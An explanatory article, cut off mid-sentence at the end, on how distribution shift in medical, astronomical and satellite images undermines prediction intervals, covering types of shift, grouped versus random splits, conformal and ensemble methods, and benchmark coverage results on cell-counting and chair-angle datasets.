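# Distribution shift in image-based regression: how changes in medical, astronomical and satellite images break prediction intervals

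## What is image-based regression, and what can shift between training and use?

Image-based regression predicts a number from a picture. The number can be a count or a continuous quantity such as an area, a volume or an angle, and the picture can come from a microscope, a hospital scanner, a telescope or a satellite. Classification, by contrast, sorts pictures into fixed categories. Most current systems for either task are deep neural networks. Developers train a network on thousands of images with known values, then run it on images whose values nobody has measured. Distribution shift is a difference in make-up between these two sets of images. The network's errors usually grow when the images change, often without any sign in its output.

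Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, assembled eight image-based regression tasks into a benchmark. In one, the model counts the cells in a computer-generated microscope image, which contains between 1 and 200 of them. In another, it estimates the area of a tumour in a single slice of a brain MRI scan, measured in pixels. In a third, it estimates how many pixels of an aerial photograph belong to buildings, and it is trained on two American cities and tested on a rural part of Austria.

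When a model predicts only a single number, the person acting on it can't judge how far off it may be. *RANO 2.0* (Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the criteria clinical trials use to decide whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, has progressed. A tumour has progressed if it grows by more than 40% in volume or more than 25% in the product of two perpendicular diameters. If an earlier scan showed 10 cm³ and a model now predicts 14.5 cm³, the predicted growth is 45%, which counts as progression. But if the true volume could plausibly lie anywhere from 12.5 to 16.5 cm³, growth could be anywhere from 25% to 65%, so it remains unclear whether the tumour has progressed.

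Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, make the same argument for models that estimate a patient's risk. They describe a man who wants a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's point estimate is 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the decision. They also acknowledge that some researchers oppose presenting uncertainty, and they do not want doctors to recite it to every patient. An interval matters less when every value in it leads to the same decision, but one needs the interval to know that. Similarly, an aid agency that uses survey predictions to rank districts by wealth and fund the poorest quarter will get the clear cases right with almost any reasonable model. Near the cut-off, predictions without intervals do not show which districts could easily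 trade places.

### Coverage, calibration and length

A prediction interval is a range $[L(x), U(x)]$ that a method attaches to an image $x$ and that should contain the true value $y$ with a stated probability. Practitioners set that probability through the miscoverage rate $\alpha$, the share of misses they will tolerate. The common choice $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 90% intervals. Coverage is the share of test images whose true value does lie inside the interval:

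$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{L(x_i) \le y_i \le U(x_i)\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, and the term after the sum sign equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Ten cell-counting images with invented numbers illustrate the calculation.

| Image | True count | 90% interval | Length | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 to 71 | 16 | yes |
| 2 | 88 | 80 to 98 | 18 | yes |
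| 3 | 105 | 96 to 116 | 20 | yes |
| 4 | 131 | 119 to 141 | 22 | yes |
| 5 | 47 | 52 to 68 | 16 | no |
| 6 | 74 | 66 to 82 | 16 | yes |
| 7 | 158 | 128 to 150 | 22 | no |
| 8 | 119 | 110 to 130 | 20 | yes |
| 9 | 93 | 84 to 102 | 18 | yes |
| 10 | 171 | 133 to 155 | 22 | no |

Seven of the ten intervals contain the true count, so coverage is 70%. Intervals are calibrated when coverage equals the stated probability, which here is 90%. These intervals are overconfident because their coverage is 20 percentage points too low. Coverage above 90% would make them conservative, which Gustafsson and colleagues consider a less serious fault. Interval length, which averages 19 cells here, also matters, because an interval from 1 to 200 on every image would always contain the true count but be useless to a biologist. Widening each interval by 8 cells at both ends would include the true counts for images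 5 and 7 and raise coverage to 90%, but it would also increase the average length to 35 cells.

Ten images are too few to show whether the intervals are miscalibrated. Perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would still contain the true value for seven or fewer out of ten independent images about 7% of the time. With 10,000 images, the size of the benchmark's cell-counting test set, the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop in coverage to 80%.

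Coverage is also an average, so it can change when the mix of cases changes, even if nothing else does. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, imagine a dermatology model whose patients are 95% white and 5% black, with coverage of 92% in the first group and 62% in the second. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 62 = 90.5%, which looks fine. At a clinic where the two groups are equally large, it would be 77%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

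### The kinds of shift

To pin down what has changed, statisticians start from the joint distribution $p(x, y)$, the probability of meeting image $x$ together with value $y$. It factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The joint distribution of images and values can be factored into the distribution of images and the distribution of values given an image, or into the distribution of values and the distribution of images given a value. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

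Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. If a model that counts building pixels is trained on cities and used on villages, its input images show more fields and fewer roofs, but the correct count for any given image stays the same. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector for dividing cells that is trained on tissue rich in them and then run on whole slides where they are rare. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same image now has a different label. The paper's example is two annotators who disagree about which cells are dividing.

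The definitions overlap more than their tidy form suggests. Label shift usually alters $p(y \mid x)$ as well, because Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

A blurred image might show either 100 or 120 cells, with equal probability in the training data. If counts of 120 become four times as common relative to counts of 100 in the new setting, the probability that the same image shows 120 cells rises to 80%. A change in $p(y)$ leaves the relation from image to value unchanged only when the image completely determines the value.

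In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) examine the causes of such changes. They add a third quantity, $z$, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly. They also ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and suggest checking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Such an edit would change a tumour outline that an annotator draws on the scan, but not a biopsy result.

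From this, Castro and colleagues derive names better suited to hospitals. Population shift is a change in $p(z)$. For example, a prostate model may be trained mostly on scans of younger men, whose glands differ in size and appearance from those of patients in clinics. Acquisition shift is a change in $p(x \mid z)$, where the same anatomy produces a different image, as when the training scans come from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and the clinics use 1.5-tesla machines. Annotation shift is concept shift caused by human annotators. If one hospital's annotators include the swollen rim in the tumour outline and another's leave it out, the same brain slice has two different tumour areas, and no one can tell from the image which one the user wants. They see no clear remedy for this other than relabelling.

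Acquisition shift has a less settled place among the formal kinds. Abdelsamea and colleagues list scanners as a cause of both covariate shift and conditional shift, their term for a change in $p(x \mid y)$. Either label can be right, depending on whether someone could mistake a new image for an old one. Suppose a new microscope is dimmer and misses faint cells. An image with 80 visible dots used to correspond to about 80 cells and now corresponds to perhaps 95. The relation from image to value has changed, so a correction that assumes covariate shift would be based on a false assumption.

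According to Castro and colleagues, population shift is harmless in principle if the training data include every kind of case in the test data, because a predictor that is right in one population is then right in the other. Support mismatch occurs when the training data lack some of those cases. In one version of the cell-counting task, training images contain 51 to 150 cells and test images contain 1 to 200, so half of the possible counts never occur in training. For those counts, the denominator in the formula above is zero, and reweighting the training images cannot make up for the missing ones. The three misses in the invented table, at counts of 47, 158 and 171, are what we would expect from a model trained with that gap.

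Routine data cleaning can create the same kind of gap. Gustafsson and colleagues removed every brain slice without tumour pixels, which is sensible for a benchmark. But if a hospital used the resulting model on whole scans, many slices would have a true value of zero, which never appeared in the training data.

In practice these changes occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, a classification study, found all five of Castro's types of shift relevant to the move from Duke University's data to two other collections. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, and those in the iCAD dataset were older. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in iCAD. Jahanifar and colleagues acknowledge that real problems do not always divide neatly into the formal categories, so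 a loss of coverage on data like these can rarely be attributed with confidence to a single cause.

### Random and grouped splits

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the network's weights on the training set. They use the validation set, which contains other images from the same source, to monitor progress and to adjust the widths of prediction intervals until coverage is right. They should not use the test set until the end. How the test images differ from the validation images determines what the test can reveal. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that researchers usually gather validation data along with the training data, whereas the network is used later and often in other clinics.

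A random split shuffles all the images before dividing them between training and testing, while a grouped split keeps every image from one patient, hospital, country or instrument in the same set. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) propose holding out whatever will be new in use, such as whole patients if the model will meet new patients, or whole centres if it will move to new centres. More images cannot make up for the wrong choice of split. For a claim about new people, 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people count as 30 cases. Repeating a faulty split a hundred times makes the result look stable but does not correct it.

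*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues on diagnosing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from brain MRI. Dividing the slices at random between training and test sets inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets, because slices from one head are nearly identical. The tumour task in the 2023 benchmark avoids this problem because Gustafsson and colleagues split it by scan. Even splitting by patient may not be enough. According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), Howard and colleagues could identify the hospital of origin from stained tissue slides almost perfectly, with a score of up to 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A model can base its predictions on these differences between hospitals, and only a test that uses different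 hospitals from training will reveal this.

In satellite images, the near-duplicates lie next to each other on the ground. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) used simulated imagery to show how a simple model memorises noise that neighbouring pixels share, so that its accuracy is overestimated near the training area. The overestimate shrinks with distance and disappears beyond the range of the correlation. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark of predictions about cities, found the largest inflation for densely sampled quantities such as population. It concluded that random splits measure interpolation within known areas and cannot reliably measure transfer to unseen ones. The gap is sometimes modest. In Sri Lanka, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) measured the share of target areas that a model finds when it may select a quarter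 of all areas. The share was 0.870 under a random split and 0.829 when the split kept administrative divisions whole. That difference reflects a harder task as well as leakage.

Grouped splits can instead make a model look worse than it is. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) repeats a simulation in which testing on held-out blocks of land badly overstated a map's error, because the training points were scattered at random over the whole area to be mapped. Every prediction on such a map has a training point nearby, so a random split is the fair test. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports both kinds of split and treats the results as bounds on the true performance, which seems reasonable when nobody knows exactly where a model will be used.

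*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes between tests on groups that are absent from training and tests on familiar groups in new proportions. Applying a wealth model to a country with no training images is an example of the first kind, and the imagined dermatology clinic, with its equal groups, is an example of the second.

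How the data are split determines whether a test of prediction intervals is demanding. A widely used family of methods guarantees coverage mathematically if the validation and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Shuffling independent cases before splitting them ensures this. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that benchmarks with random splits measure coverage only in this setting, where the guarantee applies, so good results there are weak evidence of good coverage at another hospital or in another country.

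## How do common methods build an interval, and what do they assume?

The methods with this guarantee are conformal prediction methods, which set an interval's width from a model's errors on held-out images. Gustafsson and colleagues compared one such method with four others that have no guarantee of their own. They built all five on ResNet34, a widely used 34-layer image network that converts each image into a feature vector of 512 numbers. The methods differ in what the final layers calculate from that vector and in how many networks they combine.

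### Five ways to build an interval

Split conformal prediction on absolute errors starts from a network $f$ that outputs a single number. Developers train it to minimise the squared error, run it on $n$ validation images and record each absolute error $|y_i - f(x_i)|$. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $\hat q$ is that error, the interval for a new image is

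$$C(x) = [f(x) - \hat q,\; f(x) + \hat q]$$

Errors on the training images would not do, because training has already made them small.

Suppose a cell-counting network has absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 13 and 19 cells on ten validation images. For 90% intervals, $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 11 \rceil = 10$, so $\hat q$ is the largest error, 19. If the network predicts 80 cells for a new image, the interval runs from 61 to 99. Intervals based on the ninth error, 13, would cover nine of the ten validation images, but they would cover a new image with a probability of only 9/11, or about 82%. Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ corrects for this. With eight or fewer validation images, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the interval must be infinitely long, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

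These intervals all have the same length, $2\hat q$ (38 cells here), whether the image is sharp or blurred. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, call this a major limitation, and *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) makes the same criticism.

Quantile regression avoids it by training the network to output the two ends of the interval. The $\tau$-quantile of $y$ for an image is the value that $y$ stays below with probability $\tau$, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Training minimises the pinball loss, which for an estimate $q$ is

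$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 9.5 for an estimate 10 cells too low and 0.5 for one 10 cells too high. Raising the estimate by one cell lowers the loss by 0.95 for every true value above the estimate and raises the loss by 0.05 for every true value below it. These changes cancel out when 95% of the true values lie below the estimate, which makes it the 95% quantile.

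With the exact quantiles, coverage would be 90% for every image, but a network only estimates them and can do so badly. On eleven standard regression datasets, none containing images, the quantile networks that Romano and colleagues trained averaged 88.5% coverage. They also cite experiments in which networks with a 95% target had coverage well under 50%, depending on the tuning.

A Gaussian model assumes that the possible values for an image follow a bell curve. The network outputs the curve's mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises

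$$\frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

A given error adds more to the loss when the predicted variance is small, but the second term of the loss grows with the variance. The loss for a given error is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. A network can therefore learn how noisy different images are without anyone labelling the noise, as Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. The 90% interval is $\mu(x) \pm 1.645\,\sigma(x)$.

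The Gaussian bell curve can fit poorly because it is symmetric and has no lower limit. For example, a predicted tumour area of 10 pixels with a standard deviation of 20 gets a 90% interval that starts at −23 pixels. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) reports that the Gaussian was satisfactory in its experiments, but suggests mixtures or heavier-tailed curves where it is too restrictive.

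An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights. For the plain version, Gustafsson and colleagues train five ordinary regressors, average their predictions, and use the variance of those predictions to compute the Gaussian interval. If the five predict 96, 99, 100, 101 and 104 cells, the mean is 100, the variance is 6.8 and the interval runs from about 96 to 104. This variance measures how much the predictions differ from each other, which can be far less than their error. For example, all five may predict 100 for a blurred image that could easily contain 90 cells or 110. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed that the spread of plain regressors' predictions was a worse measure of uncertainty than a variance learned in training.

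The fifth method, an ensemble of Gaussian models, combines both sources of spread. Each of the $M$ networks outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the combined mean and variance are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \hat\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean variance}}$$

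If the five networks above also predict standard deviations of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 cells, the mean variance is 36.4. Adding 6.8 gives a total variance of 43.2, so the standard deviation is 6.6 and the interval runs from about 89 to 111. The formula replaces five bell curves with one that has the same overall mean and variance, which is a crude summary when the networks disagree sharply. If two predict 60 cells and three predict 140, the single curve is centred on 108, a value none of them predicted.

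### Adjusting any interval on validation images

Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues proposed, applies the conformal idea to intervals that already vary in length. They designed it for quantile regression, but the same steps work for any starting interval $[L(x), U(x)]$. Gustafsson and colleagues adjust all five methods in this way before testing them. Each validation image gets a score

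$$E_i = \max\big(L(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - U(x_i)\big)$$

The score's size is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, and its sign is positive if the value lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. If $Q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, the adjusted interval is $[L(x) - Q,\; U(x) + Q]$. A positive $Q$ therefore widens every interval, and a negative $Q$ narrows every interval.

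The table gives invented starting intervals for the ten validation images from the earlier example. Each interval's midpoint is the network's prediction, so the absolute errors are the same as before.

| Validation image | Starting interval | True count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 60 | 57 | −3 |
| 2 | 56 to 68 | 61 | −5 |
| 3 | 64 to 76 | 77 | 1 |
| 4 | 77 to 91 | 81 | −4 |
| 5 | 82 to 98 | 96 | −2 |
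| 6 | 91 to 111 | 97 | −6 |
| 7 | 102 to 122 | 124 | 2 |
| 8 | 107 to 133 | 115 | −8 |
| 9 | 119 to 147 | 146 | −1 |
| 10 | 130 to 160 | 164 | 4 |

The starting intervals contain seven of the ten true counts. Since $k$ is again 10, $Q$ is the largest score, 4, and every interval grows by 4 cells at each end. The average length rises from 18.8 to 26.8 cells, which is still shorter than the fixed 38 cells of split conformal prediction on absolute errors.

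If every starting interval had been 6 cells longer at each end, all the scores would have been 6 lower, $Q$ would have been −2, and the adjusted intervals would have been the same. The adjustment therefore corrects starting intervals that are all too short or too long by the same amount. It can't correct errors in length that differ between images, because it adds the same amount for clear and blurred ones. Split conformal prediction on absolute errors is the special case in which the starting interval has zero length, with $L = U = f(x)$, so the score is $|y - f(x)|$.

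Gustafsson and colleagues use the 90% quantile of the scores without the finite-sample correction, so that coverage on the validation set is exactly 90%. With ten images, this would make $Q$ equal to 2 rather than 4. With the 1,000 validation images of the benchmark's wealth-prediction task, the correction would only change $Q$ from the 900th score to the 901st.

Developers can also scale the interval for each image instead of adding a constant. They divide each absolute error by an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of how large errors on such an image usually are, take the $k$-th smallest ratio $\hat q$, and use $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. According to Romano and colleagues, this works less well if the estimate comes from errors on the training set, because a deep network can shrink those errors almost to zero. For neural networks on their eleven datasets, the average interval length was 2.16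 with absolute errors, 1.81 with scaled errors and 1.40 with conformalised quantile regression, in units of the average size of the true values. Coverage was about 90% for all three.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often sort these methods by the kind of uncertainty they are supposed to capture. Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, which collecting more data does not reduce. Their example is a photograph of a blank wall, which gives few clues to how far away the wall is. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model produced the data, and it shrinks as the training set grows. They argue that a model of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify images unlike those it was trained on, which can appear under distribution shift.

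| Method | Interval length before adjustment | Uncertainty it aims to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction on absolute errors | Fixed | Total error on validation images, without separating the kinds |
| Quantile regression | Varies by image | Aleatoric |
| Gaussian model | Varies by image | Aleatoric |
| Ensemble of plain regressors | Varies by image | Epistemic |
| Ensemble of Gaussian models | Varies by image | Both |

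A single Gaussian network misses epistemic uncertainty because it does not account for uncertainty in its own parameters, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) explains. Many other settings of the weights might fit the training images equally well but predict different values for a new image. An ensemble combines the predictions from a few of these settings. In the variance formula above, the variance of the means is the epistemic part and the mean of the variances is the aleatoric part.

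Several recent papers question this division. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for many more than two concepts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not noise, yet more data of the same kind cannot remove it, while a single observation of another kind would. For example, thousands more scans from one hospital will not show whether annotators at another hospital include the swollen rim in a tumour outline, but one outline from the second hospital might.

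*Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites three experimental studies in which aleatoric measures flagged unfamiliar data better than epistemic ones did, the opposite of what Kendall and Gal's argument would suggest. The last column of the table is therefore a fair description of how each method works, but a weak basis for predicting which methods will stay reliable on new images.

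### The coverage guarantee and its proof

Suppose that the $n$ validation cases and one new test case are exchangeable, and that the network was trained on separate data. The conformal interval then satisfies

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds for any number of validation images, any distribution of the data and any network, however inaccurate. If no two scores are equal, the probability is exactly $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. The guarantee extends to all five methods because developers adjust each one on validation images, as long as they use the finite-sample quantile.

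The proof relies on ranks. Once training is over, the rule for calculating a score is fixed, so exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. Imagine adding the test image's score to the $n$ validation scores and sorting all $n+1$ of them. Nobody can calculate the test score in practice, because the true value is unknown, but it exists. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$ positions. The interval contains the true value exactly when the test score is no larger than the $k$-th smallest validation score, which means that it is in one of the first $k$ positions. The probability of this is

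$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Ties can only raise it. With ten validation images the probability is 10/11, or 90.9%.

Exchangeability makes all positions equally likely. If images from another hospital tend to have larger errors, their scores land near the top too often and coverage can fall below 90%. Weighted conformal prediction is designed to correct this by giving validation images unequal weights.

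The training images, by contrast, can come from anywhere. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) studies networks whose training data differ from the validation and test data. The guarantee still holds, but the intervals may be long. If a network's predictions at a new hospital are always 15 to 25 cells too low, intervals based on absolute errors must extend almost 25 cells in both directions. Shifting each prediction up by the average error of about 20 cells would reduce the 25 to about 5. But a small validation set gives only a noisy estimate of the average error, so the paper proposes a score that makes the correction only when the bias looks large.

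Developers can also lose the guarantee by using the validation images twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who trains two networks, keeps the one with the smaller error on the validation set, and then sets the interval width on that same set. If the chosen network's error was small partly by chance, its errors on new images will tend to be larger.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

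The guarantee is for marginal coverage, an average over test images and possible validation sets, so a developer's particular validation set may give lower coverage. If the cases are independent, with ten validation images there is about an 11% chance that the intervals cover less than 80% of new images. With 2,000 validation images, as in the benchmark's cell-counting task, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

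Even when average coverage is right, coverage can differ between kinds of image. In the worked example, the network's errors on the five images with the lowest predicted counts never exceed 7 cells. Intervals of ±19 cells are far wider than such images need, and most of the misses will fall on crowded images. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* measured coverage by subgroup on seven datasets without images. Under a mild shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

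A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, meaning a 90% probability for every individual image $x$:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee conditional coverage, which is coverage for each particular image $x$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time, even on easy data. The exact image $x$ has almost certainly never appeared before, so the data cannot rule out that its true value is very different from those of similar images, and only an interval that includes every value is safe.

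Developers can achieve coverage within a few large groups by choosing the groups in advance, for example by skin tone or scanner model, and calculating a separate $Q$ from the validation images in each. The rank argument then applies within each group, but every group needs enough validation images. In a set of 2,000 with the 95 to 5 split of the imagined dermatology patients, the smaller group would have 100, and its coverage would vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The intervals would keep their 90% coverage at a clinic where the two groups are equally large, as long as the patients within each group resemble those in the validation set.

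## How is calibration under shift tested, and what do synthetic shifts show?

The 90% guarantee no longer applies without exchangeability, so researchers have to measure coverage on shifted images whose true values they know. Gustafsson and colleagues did this for all five methods. Two of their eight datasets contain computer-generated images, so they could control the shift exactly. This makes a loss of coverage easier to explain in those two datasets than in hospital or satellite data.

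### The benchmark's procedure

Six of the twelve datasets contain real images. The other six are two synthetic datasets in three versions each, one without shift and two with it. Each dataset has between 6,592 and 20,614 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. Many of the originals were much larger (a brain slice had 240 × 240 pixels), and shrinking them reduced the computation needed for training. Training twenty networks for one dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Because the images were shrunk, the prediction errors can't be compared with those of published medical or satellite systems.

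For each method and dataset, Gustafsson and colleagues trained 20 ResNet34 networks, using the same settings throughout. They evaluated five networks picked at random and averaged the results. For the ensembles, they drew five of the 20 networks, evaluated them as a group and repeated the draw five times. They adjusted every method's intervals to exactly 90% coverage on the validation images and made no further changes before the test.

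The adjustment makes the comparison fair by starting every method at 90% coverage. Raw intervals from a badly tuned quantile network might cover only 80% of familiar images, so a test result of 70% would combine the effects of poor tuning and the shift. Once the intervals are adjusted, any large loss of coverage must come from a difference between the validation and test images. A developer's intervals would likewise look correct on all the data at hand.

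The first synthetic dataset, Cells, has 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 10,000 test images, drawn at random from 200,000 artificial microscope images. In the second, ChairAngle, the model predicts how far a rendered chair has been turned about its vertical axis, from 0° to 90°. The shifted versions exclude part of the range from the training and validation images but include it in the test images.

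| Dataset | Values in training and validation | Values in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 to 200 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| Cells-Tails | 51 to 150 | 1 to 200 |
| Cells-Gap | 1 to 49 and 151 to 200 | 1 to 200 |
| ChairAngle | 0° to 90° | 0° to 90° |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 15° to 75° | 0° to 90° |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 0° to 30° and 60° to 90° | 0° to 90° |

Even the unshifted chair dataset has tiny gaps between its training angles. The chairs come from RC-49, which shows 49 chair models at 899 angles. According to *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021), its original training images use only angles with an odd last digit, such as 20.1° and 20.3°. The benchmark's 22,050 training and validation images cover all 49 models at 450 such angles. A test chair at 20.2° therefore has an angle that never occurred in training but is only 0.1°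 from one that did.

### Coverage on cells and chairs

The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images, in percent.

| Method | Cells | Cells-Tails | Cells-Gap | ChairAngle | ChairAngle-Tails | ChairAngle-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction on absolute errors | 91.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 90.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Quantile regression | 90.5 | 52.2 | 64.5 | 90.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
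| Gaussian model | 90.3 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 69.4 |
| Ensemble of plain regressors | 89.9 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 75.0 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian models | 90.1 | 58.7 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 61.7 | 73.1 |

Without a shift, every method's coverage is within about a percentage point of 90%. Under a shift, coverage falls to 75% or lower for every method, and the plain ensemble's intervals miss the true value for half of the Cells-Tails images. The conformal guarantee makes no visible difference when the shift violates its assumption.

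The result also holds for networks that other people trained. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) tested 95% intervals on the same synthetic datasets. The intervals from an ensemble of Gaussian models contained the true value for 94.4% of the test images on Cells and 95.2% on ChairAngle. Coverage fell to 56.0% on Cells-Tails, 74.5% on Cells-Gap, 64.7% on ChairAngle-Tails and 74.9% on ChairAngle-Gap.

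### How much the figures can bear

Gustafsson and colleagues repeated most of the evaluation with 80% and 95% intervals to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of 90%, and they found the same pattern. On Cells-Tails, split conformal prediction covered 48% of the images when it should have covered 80%, and 59% when it should have covered 95%. Using 95% intervals instead of 90% ones raised coverage by less than four percentage points, so a user can't make up for this kind of shift by asking for slightly higher coverage.

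Small differences between methods in the table are less reliable than they look. The paper gives a spread for each figure, but this measures variation between the five evaluations, not the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. For the synthetic sets, variation between training runs is much larger than that uncertainty. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images adds a standard error of about 0.5 points, while the spread on Cells-Gap was 13 points between quantile regression networks and 11 between Gaussian networks. The two methods' averages, 64.5% and 66.0%, are therefore indistinguishable. The spread for ensembles is probably too small, because two random draws of five from the same 20 networks share 1.25 networks on average.

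A bigger omission is that Gustafsson and colleagues report interval length only for validation images. That is enough for split conformal prediction on absolute errors, whose intervals always have the same length, but the other four methods can return longer intervals on unfamiliar images. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether an ensemble widened its intervals too little on the test images or didn't widen them at all. A method could also score well by returning very long intervals on the test set, and the validation lengths would not reveal it.

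Yi and Bessa measured interval length on the test images and found that this does happen. One of their comparison methods uses a random search called pSGLD to draw many plausible sets of network weights, then combines their predictions. Its intervals covered 85% of Cells-Tails, far more than any ensemble's, but they averaged 440 cells in length on images that never contain more than 200 cells.

Test images that resemble each other are a problem mainly for the real datasets. The 6,252 brain slices in the test set come from about 97 scans, or about 64 per scan, and a model that misjudges one slice will often misjudge its neighbours. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of images by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per scan and $\rho$ is the correlation between hits within a scan. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 6,252 slices equivalent to about 860 independent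 ones and raise the standard error from 0.4 to 1.0 points.

Resemblance between training and validation images can do more harm, because it makes the intervals too short from the start. For the stained-tissue and aerial datasets, Gustafsson and colleagues cut large images into patches. The split between training and validation patches is 80 to 20, to the nearest patch, which suggests that they shuffled the patches individually instead of keeping all the patches from each large image in the same set. If so, many validation patches had close neighbours in the training set.

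*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* measured the effect of a similar choice on sensor records from jet engines. Holding out random rows for calibration instead of whole engines lowered the coverage of conformal methods on new engines by 2 to 6 points and made their intervals 10% to 30% shorter. That comparison involved no other shift, so a few points of the coverage lost on tissue and aerial images may come from the split. The synthetic results are largely free of this problem, at least for Cells, whose images were drawn at random.

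### Other ways to score intervals

Coverage at one level is easy to interpret, but it is not the usual measure in the research literature. Expected calibration error averages the gap between actual and stated coverage over $m$ miscoverage rates $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1:

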